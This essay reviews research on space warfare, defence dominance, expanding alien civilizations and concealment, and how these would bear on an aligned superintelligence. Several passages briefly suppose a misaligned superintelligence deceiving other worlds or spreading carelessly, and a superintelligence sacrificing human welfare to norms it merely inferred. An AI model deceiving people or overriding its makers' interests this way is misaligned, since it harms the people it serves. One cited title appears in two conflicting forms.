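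A superintelligence would have the same difficulty even if it understood its neighbour perfectly, because it would still be uncertain about agents it had never observed. The difficulty also applies to peaceful choices. If a neighbour is known to return cooperation, the case for collaborating holds over 60 steps after the first only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is at most 0.459, or at most 0.85 if no unseen agent would help. Dam therefore recommends neither striking nor restraint.

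## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space

In Dam's main example, a first strike destroys the neighbour 90 per cent of the time. That may be realistic if the neighbour lives on one planet, but a civilization that had spread across a galaxy would be much harder to destroy. If such a civilization could hold its territory even against an equal, neither would need to eliminate the other to be safe.

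In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a war between Andromeda and the Milky Way, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. In each galaxy, a single AI-run civilization uses the energy of every star and has nothing useful left to invent. Millidge assumes that the two civilizations' resources are within about a factor of ten of each other, that both have prepared for war, and that nothing travels faster than light. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would be extremely unlikely to wipe it out. He adds that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points.

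### Lasers, projectiles and invasion ships

Stars in these galaxies would have Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that capture most of a star's light and could power enormous lasers. By Millidge's figures, a whole galaxy's lasers could deliver 10³⁵ watts to one spot. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the lasers could deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge says ten microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures.) The victims would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

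However, the attacker has to aim with old information. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but artificial habitats can change course at random. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, it could end up 160 billion km from where the attacker expected, about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the sun.

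An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the beam would also spread out on the way. This is right, although the amount of spreading depends on the wavelength. An infrared laser 3,000 km wide would light up a disc about 20 million km across. With a galaxy's output behind it, the beam would still be about 250 billion times as bright as sunlight on Earth, so the attacker could sweep it over every place where the habitat might be. If a trillion joules per square metre is enough to destroy the habitat, the sweep would use the galaxy's entire output for nine days. Destroying a billion habitats this way would take about 25 million years, during which the habitats would keep moving.

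Projectiles can hit moving targets because they can detect them and steer on the way. At close to the speed of light they need no explosives, since the collision does the damage. But the light from their launch arrives before they do, which gives the defender time to respond. For a projectile that travels d light-years at a fraction v of light speed, the warning is at most d(1/v − 1) years. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would give up to about 280,000 years of warning. Even a defender that noticed it only once it was inside the defender's own galaxy might have decades or centuries to respond.

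The defender can also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors and boil off part of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile knocked off course will almost certainly hit nothing. According to the critique, this takes more energy than Millidge suggests, with an estimated 10²⁰ joules needed to deflect a million-tonne projectile from one light-hour away. But at 90 per cent of light speed that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

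Detection is less certain. An attacker could keep its projectiles cold and dark, surround them with decoys, split them into small warheads near the target and time thousands of them to arrive together. Millidge thinks the defender would probably still see them, though he says this isn't guaranteed, because large, fast objects are rare between galaxies and would be noticeable when they hit gas or dust.

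Invasion ships have the further problem of stopping. The attacker can use lasers at home to push a ship up to speed, but it can't count on finding any at the other end, so the ship has to carry fuel for braking. If v is the ship's speed and u the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of light speed, then

mass before braking / mass that arrives = ((1 + v)/(1 − v))^(1/(2u)).

If a ship's exhaust leaves at 10 per cent of the speed of light, a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs a mass of 243 tonnes before braking, including fuel, for every tonne that comes to a stop. At 90 per cent of light speed, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. At 10 per cent, it needs less than three tonnes, but takes 25 million years to travel 2.5 million light years.

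A ship could save this fuel with a magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. Millidge replies that either method would be visible, because a rocket has to point its exhaust at the enemy to slow down and a sail heats the gas around it. The fleet might be braking for thousands of years in full view of a defender with factories and weapons all around it.

### Why conquest might not pay

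Millidge expects an attacker to begin with lasers and projectiles, bombard the defender for millions of years, and then slip in self-replicating probes that build factories in the ruins. The attacker would have to wait five million years to see what its first shots had done. Suppose it uses 30 per cent of its own resources on the war, has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and would find half of the enemy's galaxy still usable if it won. It would then be giving up 30 per cent of its resources for an average gain of 5 per cent of the enemy's galaxy, so even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could make more of them by not attacking.

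In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Billions of undefended stars would be better targets for anyone who only wanted resources.

These arguments don't apply to an attacker that values the defender's ruin. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, the futurist imagines a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to take resources from a neighbour that causes it. An aligned superintelligence might have the same motive if a rival were filling its own galaxy with suffering minds, but defence dominance would protect that rival too.

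To survive, Millidge's defender also has to keep its whole society permanently organised around the possibility of war. It has to pull the hydrogen out of its stars, distribute it among billions of habitats, and keep them moving. This wastes energy and prevents it from building very large minds, which need their parts close together to think quickly. The defender can't wait for a threat to appear before dispersing, because a laser arrives without warning.

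Assuming that both sides are equal limits the argument's conclusion, but it doesn't make the argument circular, as the critique claims it does. Two equal sides could both be easy to destroy, as two gunfighters are. Korhonen's *MAD with aliens* (2013) cites an estimate that rocky planets in the Milky Way are typically 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, so civilizations that meet are unlikely to be the same age. They could still be equally advanced if technology has a ceiling and both have reached it, but one might hold a hundred galaxies and the other only one. An attacker with a hundredfold advantage would still lose a contest in which deflection takes a millionth of the resources that attack does, but it might win in some other way. Millidge also leaves out alliances and spying, and he discusses hacking only in a note, where he expects it to favour defenders.

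### How distance changes the balance

Sandberg says that distance protects targets even within the solar system, since a missile aimed at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, leaving them time to move. But in Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris would all be very dangerous. He concludes that war is unlikely at some scales but not at others.

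The following table compares three distances, on the assumption that a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second and that a trillion joules per square metre will destroy it.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | How far the habitat could have drifted | Time the sun's whole output would take to burn that region | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
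|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 6.3 million km | 4 days | 11 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 6.5 million years | 280,000 years |

A rival ten light-years away with a single star could hunt down habitats one by one. The defender could respond by moving its habitats more. If they changed speed by 100 metres per second, the rival would need about a year to hunt down each one instead of an hour. This fits Millidge's view that neighbouring solar systems would be much more evenly matched than galaxies, with only a small advantage for defence.

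At the largest scale, the expansion of the universe separates regions so quickly that no attack sent from one could ever reach the other. A superintelligence could not neutralize a rival that far away, but the rival could not harm it either.

### A civilization on one planet

Humanity can't use any of these defences yet, because it lives on a single planet whose orbit anyone can predict. Korhonen calculates that one tonne travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons by the estimate he uses. He also considers an interstellar probe, based on a 1970s design, heading for Earth at 12 per cent of light speed. A telescope like Hubble might detect its heat 12 to 24 hours before it struck with an energy of about 145 gigatons. A probe built as a weapon would be harder to see.

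A peaceful probe and a weapon can therefore look the same. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous civilization may be one that can build such craft but still lives around a single star, because it has so much to fear from any other civilization that can build them. He advises caution about sending our own interstellar missions.

80,000 Hours presenter Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's argument in a video, considers humanity most vulnerable while it depends on a few predictable objects. But he thinks an alien attack in the next thousand years is pretty unlikely, since none has come in the past billion years. By then, people could have backup settlements on random orbits around the sun. An aligned superintelligence could presumably build them sooner, and they would also help against rivals from Earth.

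### Retaliation that can wait

Korhonen argues that a rational civilization would avoid an unprovoked attack even on a weak neighbour it feared. He compares the temptation to attack with a military study group's 1954 proposal to President Eisenhower to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. The proposal failed partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

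Korhonen reasons that nobody would bother to destroy a civilization that could never do any harm, so any victim worth attacking could eventually retaliate. But an attacker that fears its neighbour's rapid technological growth may strike while that neighbour is still helpless. In that case, deterrence depends on somebody surviving or witnessing the attack.

If the victim has ten settlements away from its home planet, and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. Survivors could take a century to build a weapon to retaliate, whereas a nuclear power on Earth has to keep its forces ready to fire within minutes, which makes accidents more likely. By Korhonen's figures, a weapon of a few tonnes might be enough. Survivors would also have fewer reasons to hold back, because fallout can't drift between stars. Korhonen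 also warns of undetected witnesses, like the unseen agents in Dam's model.

In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) is much more pessimistic, arguing that attacks in space could come from any direction, that fortifications would be useless, and that victims might never learn whom to punish. Branwen and Millidge disagree partly because they consider different targets. Branwen's weapons include asteroids that can shatter planets, and a planet can't dodge. Doubts about who attacked would protect an attacker less if the survivors knew of only one other civilization nearby. They might even retaliate against the wrong civilization.

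### Colonies at war

Humanity's descendants could become adversaries too. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued that space colonies would develop into many species with their own politics and religions. Torres predicted that these species would constantly fear one another when they weren't fighting, as in Hobbes's state of nature.

Ćirković replies that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that descendants who design their own minds would leave it behind. This is his weakest argument, because in Fearon's account secrets or broken promises can cause war without aggressive instincts. He argues more persuasively that logistics would give defenders of a planetary system an overwhelming advantage unless the attacker had far superior technology, which he thinks is unlikely between human factions. He also notes that people would become more diverse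 even if they stayed on Earth, where their enemies would be much closer.

Torres mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release. An attacker that only wanted to kill the inhabitants would need far less.

Attackers could also send messages, like the hostile program Naudé describes. Ćirković expects fanatics to spread their ideas by radio instead of sending fleets, and civilizations to get better at resisting them. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers a misaligned superintelligence that tricks other planets into listening to it. Some worlds might survive by cutting themselves off, perhaps with help from their own superintelligence.

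### Dangers that distance may not stop

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone worries about catastrophes that could spread through a galaxy from a single source. Examples include a swarm of self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The most extreme is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone thinks that among hundreds of thousands of independent civilizations, one will almost inevitably cause such a disaster, by accident or on purpose, unless something governs them all.

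If 100,000 civilizations each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off vacuum decay, the chance that at least one would do so within 10,000 years is about 63 per cent. But if the laws of physics don't allow vacuum decay, the chance is zero however many civilizations there are. One reader of the essay objected that most of the dangers on Stone's list either rely on shaky physics or, like the self-replicating machines, can be defended against.

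A vacuum decay bubble growing at light speed would eventually catch anything slower that the expansion of the universe hadn't already carried out of its reach. Because expansion limits the bubble's reach, Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem, though "local" could include the whole Milky Way. Another reader suggested that some people would always escape because probes would already be flying apart at close to the speed of light, but that speed alone wouldn't save them.

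Vacuum decay would be a poor weapon of conquest because it leaves nothing to take, but it might be an excellent threat. A rival that could trigger it could retaliate against any attacker in reach, even if the rival was otherwise weak.

### Keeping what one settles

Even a perfect defence protects only what a civilization already has. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition with "locusts", agents that care about little except consuming and spreading. A civilization that consults its people and spares other living things may expand more slowly than one that sacrifices everything for speed. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on such competition, though imposing them carries many risks.

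One reader answered that defenders have perhaps an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, so leaving the locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. This assumes that locusts get nothing if defence is easier, but they could still reach empty space first. If locusts leave Earth at 99 per cent of light speed and a kinder civilization leaves at the same time at 90 per cent, the locusts reach every distant star first, and the defender's advantage then helps them keep those stars. If the kinder civilization leaves a thousand years earlier, the locusts overtake it after 9,900 light-years, and the kinder civilization can hold everything closer than that.

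The civilization could do better by copying the locusts' speed but not their values, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests. Small, fast probes could claim and guard distant galaxies, and people could decide later how to use those galaxies. The probes would have to remain loyal for millions of years. The civilization would also have to survive while still on Earth, where distance would not protect anyone from the locusts.

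A rival that starts from a distant galaxy is easier to coexist with. It can't claim the aligned system's neighbourhood first unless it has a very long head start, and once both have settled their regions, neither would gain by attacking the other. Wiblin expects the universe to become a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. An aligned superintelligence might never be able to neutralize its neighbours in such a universe, but it could keep its people safe by dispersing them and watching the borders.

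Wiblin and Millidge both infer that early settlement matters a great deal, but how much depends on where the competition starts. If two civilizations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light and one starts a century late, the border between them moves by about 50 light-years, a tiny part of the distance between galaxies. If both start from Earth and expand equally fast, the one that leaves a century late could lose every star beyond the solar system.

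## Whether anyone is out there and whether hiding is possible

Nobody has found another civilization, so an aligned superintelligence would have to guess whether it will ever share a border with one. It could base the guess on models of how life arises and spreads, and on what astronomers have looked for and not found.

### Why humanity seems early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. It uses a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, in which life has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of these steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice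 as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilization.

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life, most civilizations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

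They explain humanity's early date by a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in their territory, anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before that happened. Their model has three parameters:

- how steeply the chance of an expanding civilization rises with time, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth;
- how often such civilizations arise, which they estimate by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when they begin;
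- how fast they expand, which they estimate from the fact that nobody has seen one.

The faster a civilization expands, the less warning it gives. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, people on Earth could see a civilization coming from a billion light-years away for nine billion years if it travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only about 110 million years if it travelled at nine-tenths. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if civilizations expand quickly, which is why Hanson and colleagues conclude that they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

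"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. It also estimates that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Civilizations that never expand could be more common than those that do, but under the model we would still be unlikely to find them. They would have to outnumber expanding civilizations by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in our galaxy. If each lasted a million years, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to one for us to expect one to be active there now. Ratios that high would also mean that civilizations like ours almost never go on to expand.

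### How much depends on the hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills and colleagues challenge Carter's model but don't claim to have refuted it. They think the origin of humans, or of something like them, may have been more predictable than the model implies. If they are right, we no longer need a deadline to explain when humans appeared, but it becomes harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

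Some astronomers think small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, partly because of their flares. That would also make it less surprising that humanity appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. For example, many planets may be covered by deep oceans, where flares would matter less.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) leaves out the hard steps. Its model uses only the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed, and the earliest date anyone could launch them. If x is the average number of launches that could have reached a typical galaxy by now, the machines have filled a share of the universe equal to 1 − e⁻ˣ. A tenfold increase in launches, from x = 0.69 to x = 6.9, therefore takes the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full.

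If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the machines travel at a tenth of light speed, only one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe. At close to light speed, one per billion galaxies is enough.

People could exist only in a region that such machines hadn't reached, so they would see an empty neighbourhood even if the machines had filled nearly everywhere else. The emptiness therefore doesn't show that almost nobody has ever launched them. Kipping also considers a rule that gives more weight to universes with more observers. If the conditions that produce launches also produce civilizations, the number of observers rises with the launch rate until the machines start to run out of empty space. It peaks when about 63 per cent of the universe is full. Kipping acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of this kind of reasoning, so the figure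 isn't conclusive.

### The chance that nobody is there

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued for a less crowded universe in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long civilizations remain detectable. People usually use a single number for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows about some of them.

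Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance of a civilization arising around each is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a quadrillion. There is then about a 50 per cent chance that nobody is there, because at one in a quadrillion the expected number of civilizations is only 0.0001. The average across the two cases is 50, which on its own would make an empty galaxy seem almost impossible.

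Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the single estimates in the Drake equation with ranges that reflected scientific uncertainty, then accounted for the failure to detect any alien civilization. They found a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Both probabilities vary widely because they depend on how the uncertainty is represented, especially about the origin of life.

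Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's result is compatible with Hanson's model, which describes what follows if expanding civilizations explain why humanity appeared so early, because they didn't treat that early appearance as evidence. Both make a rival near the sun unlikely, but only Hanson's model makes it likely that an aligned system will eventually meet one.

### How an earlier civilization would limit a later one

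In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist S. Jay Olson studies what would happen if astronomers saw an expanding civilization far away. Olson assumes that both sides expand at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The observed civilization has a head start, because it has been growing since the light astronomers see left it.

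His formula gives the following results if the other civilization is 3 billion light-years away and appears to be just starting out, and if people begin to expand on the day they see it. Distances and volumes are on the universe's present scale.

| Speed of both sides, as a share of light speed | Nearest border | Volume left for the later side, in cubic billions of light-years | Share of what it could have had alone |
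|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,050 million light-years | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 600 million light-years | 1,150 | 27% |
| 90% | 150 million light-years | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 15 million light-years | 120 | 0.6% |

Better engines help the later side only up to about three-quarters of light speed, because beyond that the other side's head start outweighs the extra reach. If two such civilizations appear at that distance, 90 degrees apart in the sky, the later side will meet a border in every direction once expansion is faster than about 76 per cent of light speed. With a single competitor, though, even expansion at 99 per cent would leave the later side far more galaxies than people can now imagine using.

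Olson ignores fighting and sharing, and he notes that very fast expanders are the least likely to be visible in time. He also suggests that a civilization might expand by accident. Even if most alien species had no worldly ambitions, one carelessly designed superintelligence could spread across the cosmos. The first alien rival an aligned system met might therefore be a misaligned superintelligence built by another species.

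### What the searches have found

A civilization that captures starlight to do work must eventually release that energy as heat, which astronomers can look for in infrared light. In the G-HAT survey, Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE telescope. They found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat. In 50 galaxies the figure could have been above 50 per cent, but warm dust around young stars can produce the same infrared glow.

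Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024 it reported seven candidates among 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years, and it later added three more. All ten are small, dim stars that seemed to give off more infrared light than expected. In the original seven, the excess made up about 7 to 17 per cent of the total light.

WISE's images are blurred, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can blend with it and make the star look unusually warm. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared light came from the stars' positions. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) then used the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the candidates.

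| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D and E | Conclusive: Webb shows a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star |
| G | Strong: a radio source more than five arcseconds away is the bright core of a galaxy |
| B and C | Strong: radio or infrared observations show another object nearby |
| A | Suggestive: there is a radio source nearby |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
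| I | No obvious sign so far |

Candidate I is little cause for excitement, because D also showed no obvious sign of a background galaxy until Webb observed it. Another paper in the series, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten candidates.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the project had expected few false alarms. It had applied the odds of a chance alignment, about 1.2 in 100,000, only to the 200,000 stars with clear signals at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars may have had clear signals only because of a galaxy behind them. Applying the odds to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, although many of those galaxies would have failed the project's other tests.

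These searches make it unlikely that civilizations commonly use most of a nearby galaxy's light. They can't rule out a civilization that uses 1 per cent of the light or lives on a few planets. The Hephaistos search covered only about one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars. The searches are also weak evidence against Hanson's fast expanders, because their light would reach us only shortly before they did.

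### What gives a civilization away

An AI civilization would find it hard to avoid giving off heat, because computing produces it. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle release less heat, but they would still have to correct errors.

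Cooling the computers reduces this minimum but makes the remaining heat harder to get rid of. A surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates a ten-thousandth as much power per square metre. A shell radiating the sun's entire output at 300 degrees above absolute zero would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth-sun distance. At 30 degrees, the radius would have to be 170 times the Earth-sun distance, more than five times as far out as Neptune. Such a shell would glow mostly at wavelengths WISE couldn't detect, but a telescope built for those wavelengths could find it.

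A civilization that uses less power is easier to hide. Dust in the inner solar system turns about a ten-millionth of the sun's light into heat. A civilization that gave off no more heat than this dust could still use about 2 million times as much power as humanity does today.

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far away a civilization with today's human instruments could detect today's human technology. The strongest signals are planetary radar beams, like those the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent before it collapsed in 2020, which would be detectable from about 12,000 light-years away. Nitrogen dioxide pollution would be detectable from only about 5.7 light-years away, and that would require a space telescope NASA is still planning.

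The radar distance is the maximum range at which the signals could eventually be detected. Arecibo's beams have been travelling for only about 60 years, and they were narrow and brief, so a listener would have to be in a beam's path and listening as it passed.

Oxygen has been building up in Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, and light needs only about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. So anyone in the Milky Way with a good enough telescope could have known for a very long time that Earth probably has life.

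### Cloaking, silence and quiet expansion

In 2016 Kipping and Alex Teachey worked out how to hide a planet from astronomers who look for the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Earth could shine lasers at those astronomers to fill in the missing light. A 30-megawatt laser running for about ten hours a year would hide Earth from a survey like NASA's Kepler mission. Hiding it at all wavelengths would take about 250 megawatts, while hiding only signs of life such as oxygen would take about 160 kilowatts.

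That would take few resources, but people would have to know where the observers were. The lasers would also not hide Earth from a telescope that photographed it directly, or from anyone who had studied it before the cloaking began.

Radio silence is simpler, but it has drawbacks too. Astronomers would have to stop using planetary radar to track asteroids that might hit Earth, though an aligned superintelligence could probably replace it with more telescopes.

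Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, suggests that a civilization could expand without becoming conspicuous. He argues that once it has AI-run industry in space, it will want backups of its knowledge and biology around other stars but won't need an empire. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth in nine hours. This leaves out the energy needed to stop. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

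In a speculative proposal, the independent researcher Ivliev takes the absence of alien probes near Earth as a sign that no old civilization with this ability has existed within reach. But nobody has searched the solar system well enough to find a dormant 10-kilogram object.

Quiet expansion isn't perfectly secret either, since any one of the 10,000 probes could reveal where they all came from.

### Whether to hide or expand

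Hiding would not stop one of Hanson's expanding civilizations, which takes every galaxy it reaches whether or not anyone there is broadcasting. In his model, the only protection is to settle space earlier. If nobody else exists, there is nothing to hide from, and hiding permanently gives up nearly all the resources people could have had.

Concealment makes most sense against a hidden attacker nearby, like those in the dark forest argument. An attacker that destroyed every planet with life would probably have acted already, because Earth's oxygen has been visible for so long. One that waits for signs of technology may not have noticed anything yet. Earth has leaked radio signals for about a century, so they have passed roughly 10,000 stars, or one in ten million of the galaxy's. If one star in a million had somebody listening, the chance that the signals had reached any of them would be about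 1 per cent. It is therefore too late to hide from the closest stars, but not too late to hide from almost all the others.

A temporary silence would also sacrifice little. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the farthest distance anything leaving today could reach at about 16.6 billion light-years. That limit shrinks by about one light-year a year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume. The loss is greater if a rival is already on its way, and a silent civilization can't recruit allies or make treaties. But an aligned system could spend several centuries building better telescopes and dispersing people within the solar system before it did anything conspicuous.

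Once a civilization expands quickly, it can't easily go quiet. If it spreads at more than about 26 per cent of light speed, colonies in over half of its eventual territory will never be able to send a message home, because the expansion of the universe will carry their galaxies out of contact. Close to light speed, the share rises to seven-eighths. Those in the home galaxy could not give these colonies new orders, or even learn that one had started a war.

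Such colonies would nonetheless survive an attack on Earth, so an aligned superintelligence that valued people wherever they lived would have good reason to establish them. As Olson points out, a superintelligence that cared only about Earth would gain nothing from colonies that could never send anything back.

### Fitting in with whoever is already there

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that if a "cosmic host" exists, people have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects its norms. The host is whatever being or group of beings has preferences and agreements that prevail on the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations or their AIs, whoever runs the computer if our world is a simulation, or something supernatural. Bostrom suggests that caring only about life from Earth might be selfish, and that insisting on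 human values everywhere might be both arrogant and dangerous.

Nobody knows what the norms are. A superintelligence might guess that older civilizations would object to the destruction of inhabited planets, or to a newcomer that seized every galaxy in reach. People would lose little if it avoided both. But it could also persuade itself that the host wanted something terrible, and astronomical evidence would probably not correct the mistake. Its makers would have to decide how much human welfare it could sacrifice to norms it had only inferred.

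Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on finding neighbours, since some of the possible hosts lie outside the observable universe. It also gives a reason to doubt the value of secrecy, because a civilization that hides from a hostile neighbour also hides from any friendly one. If the host can already see everything, staying silent won't conceal the civilization from it.
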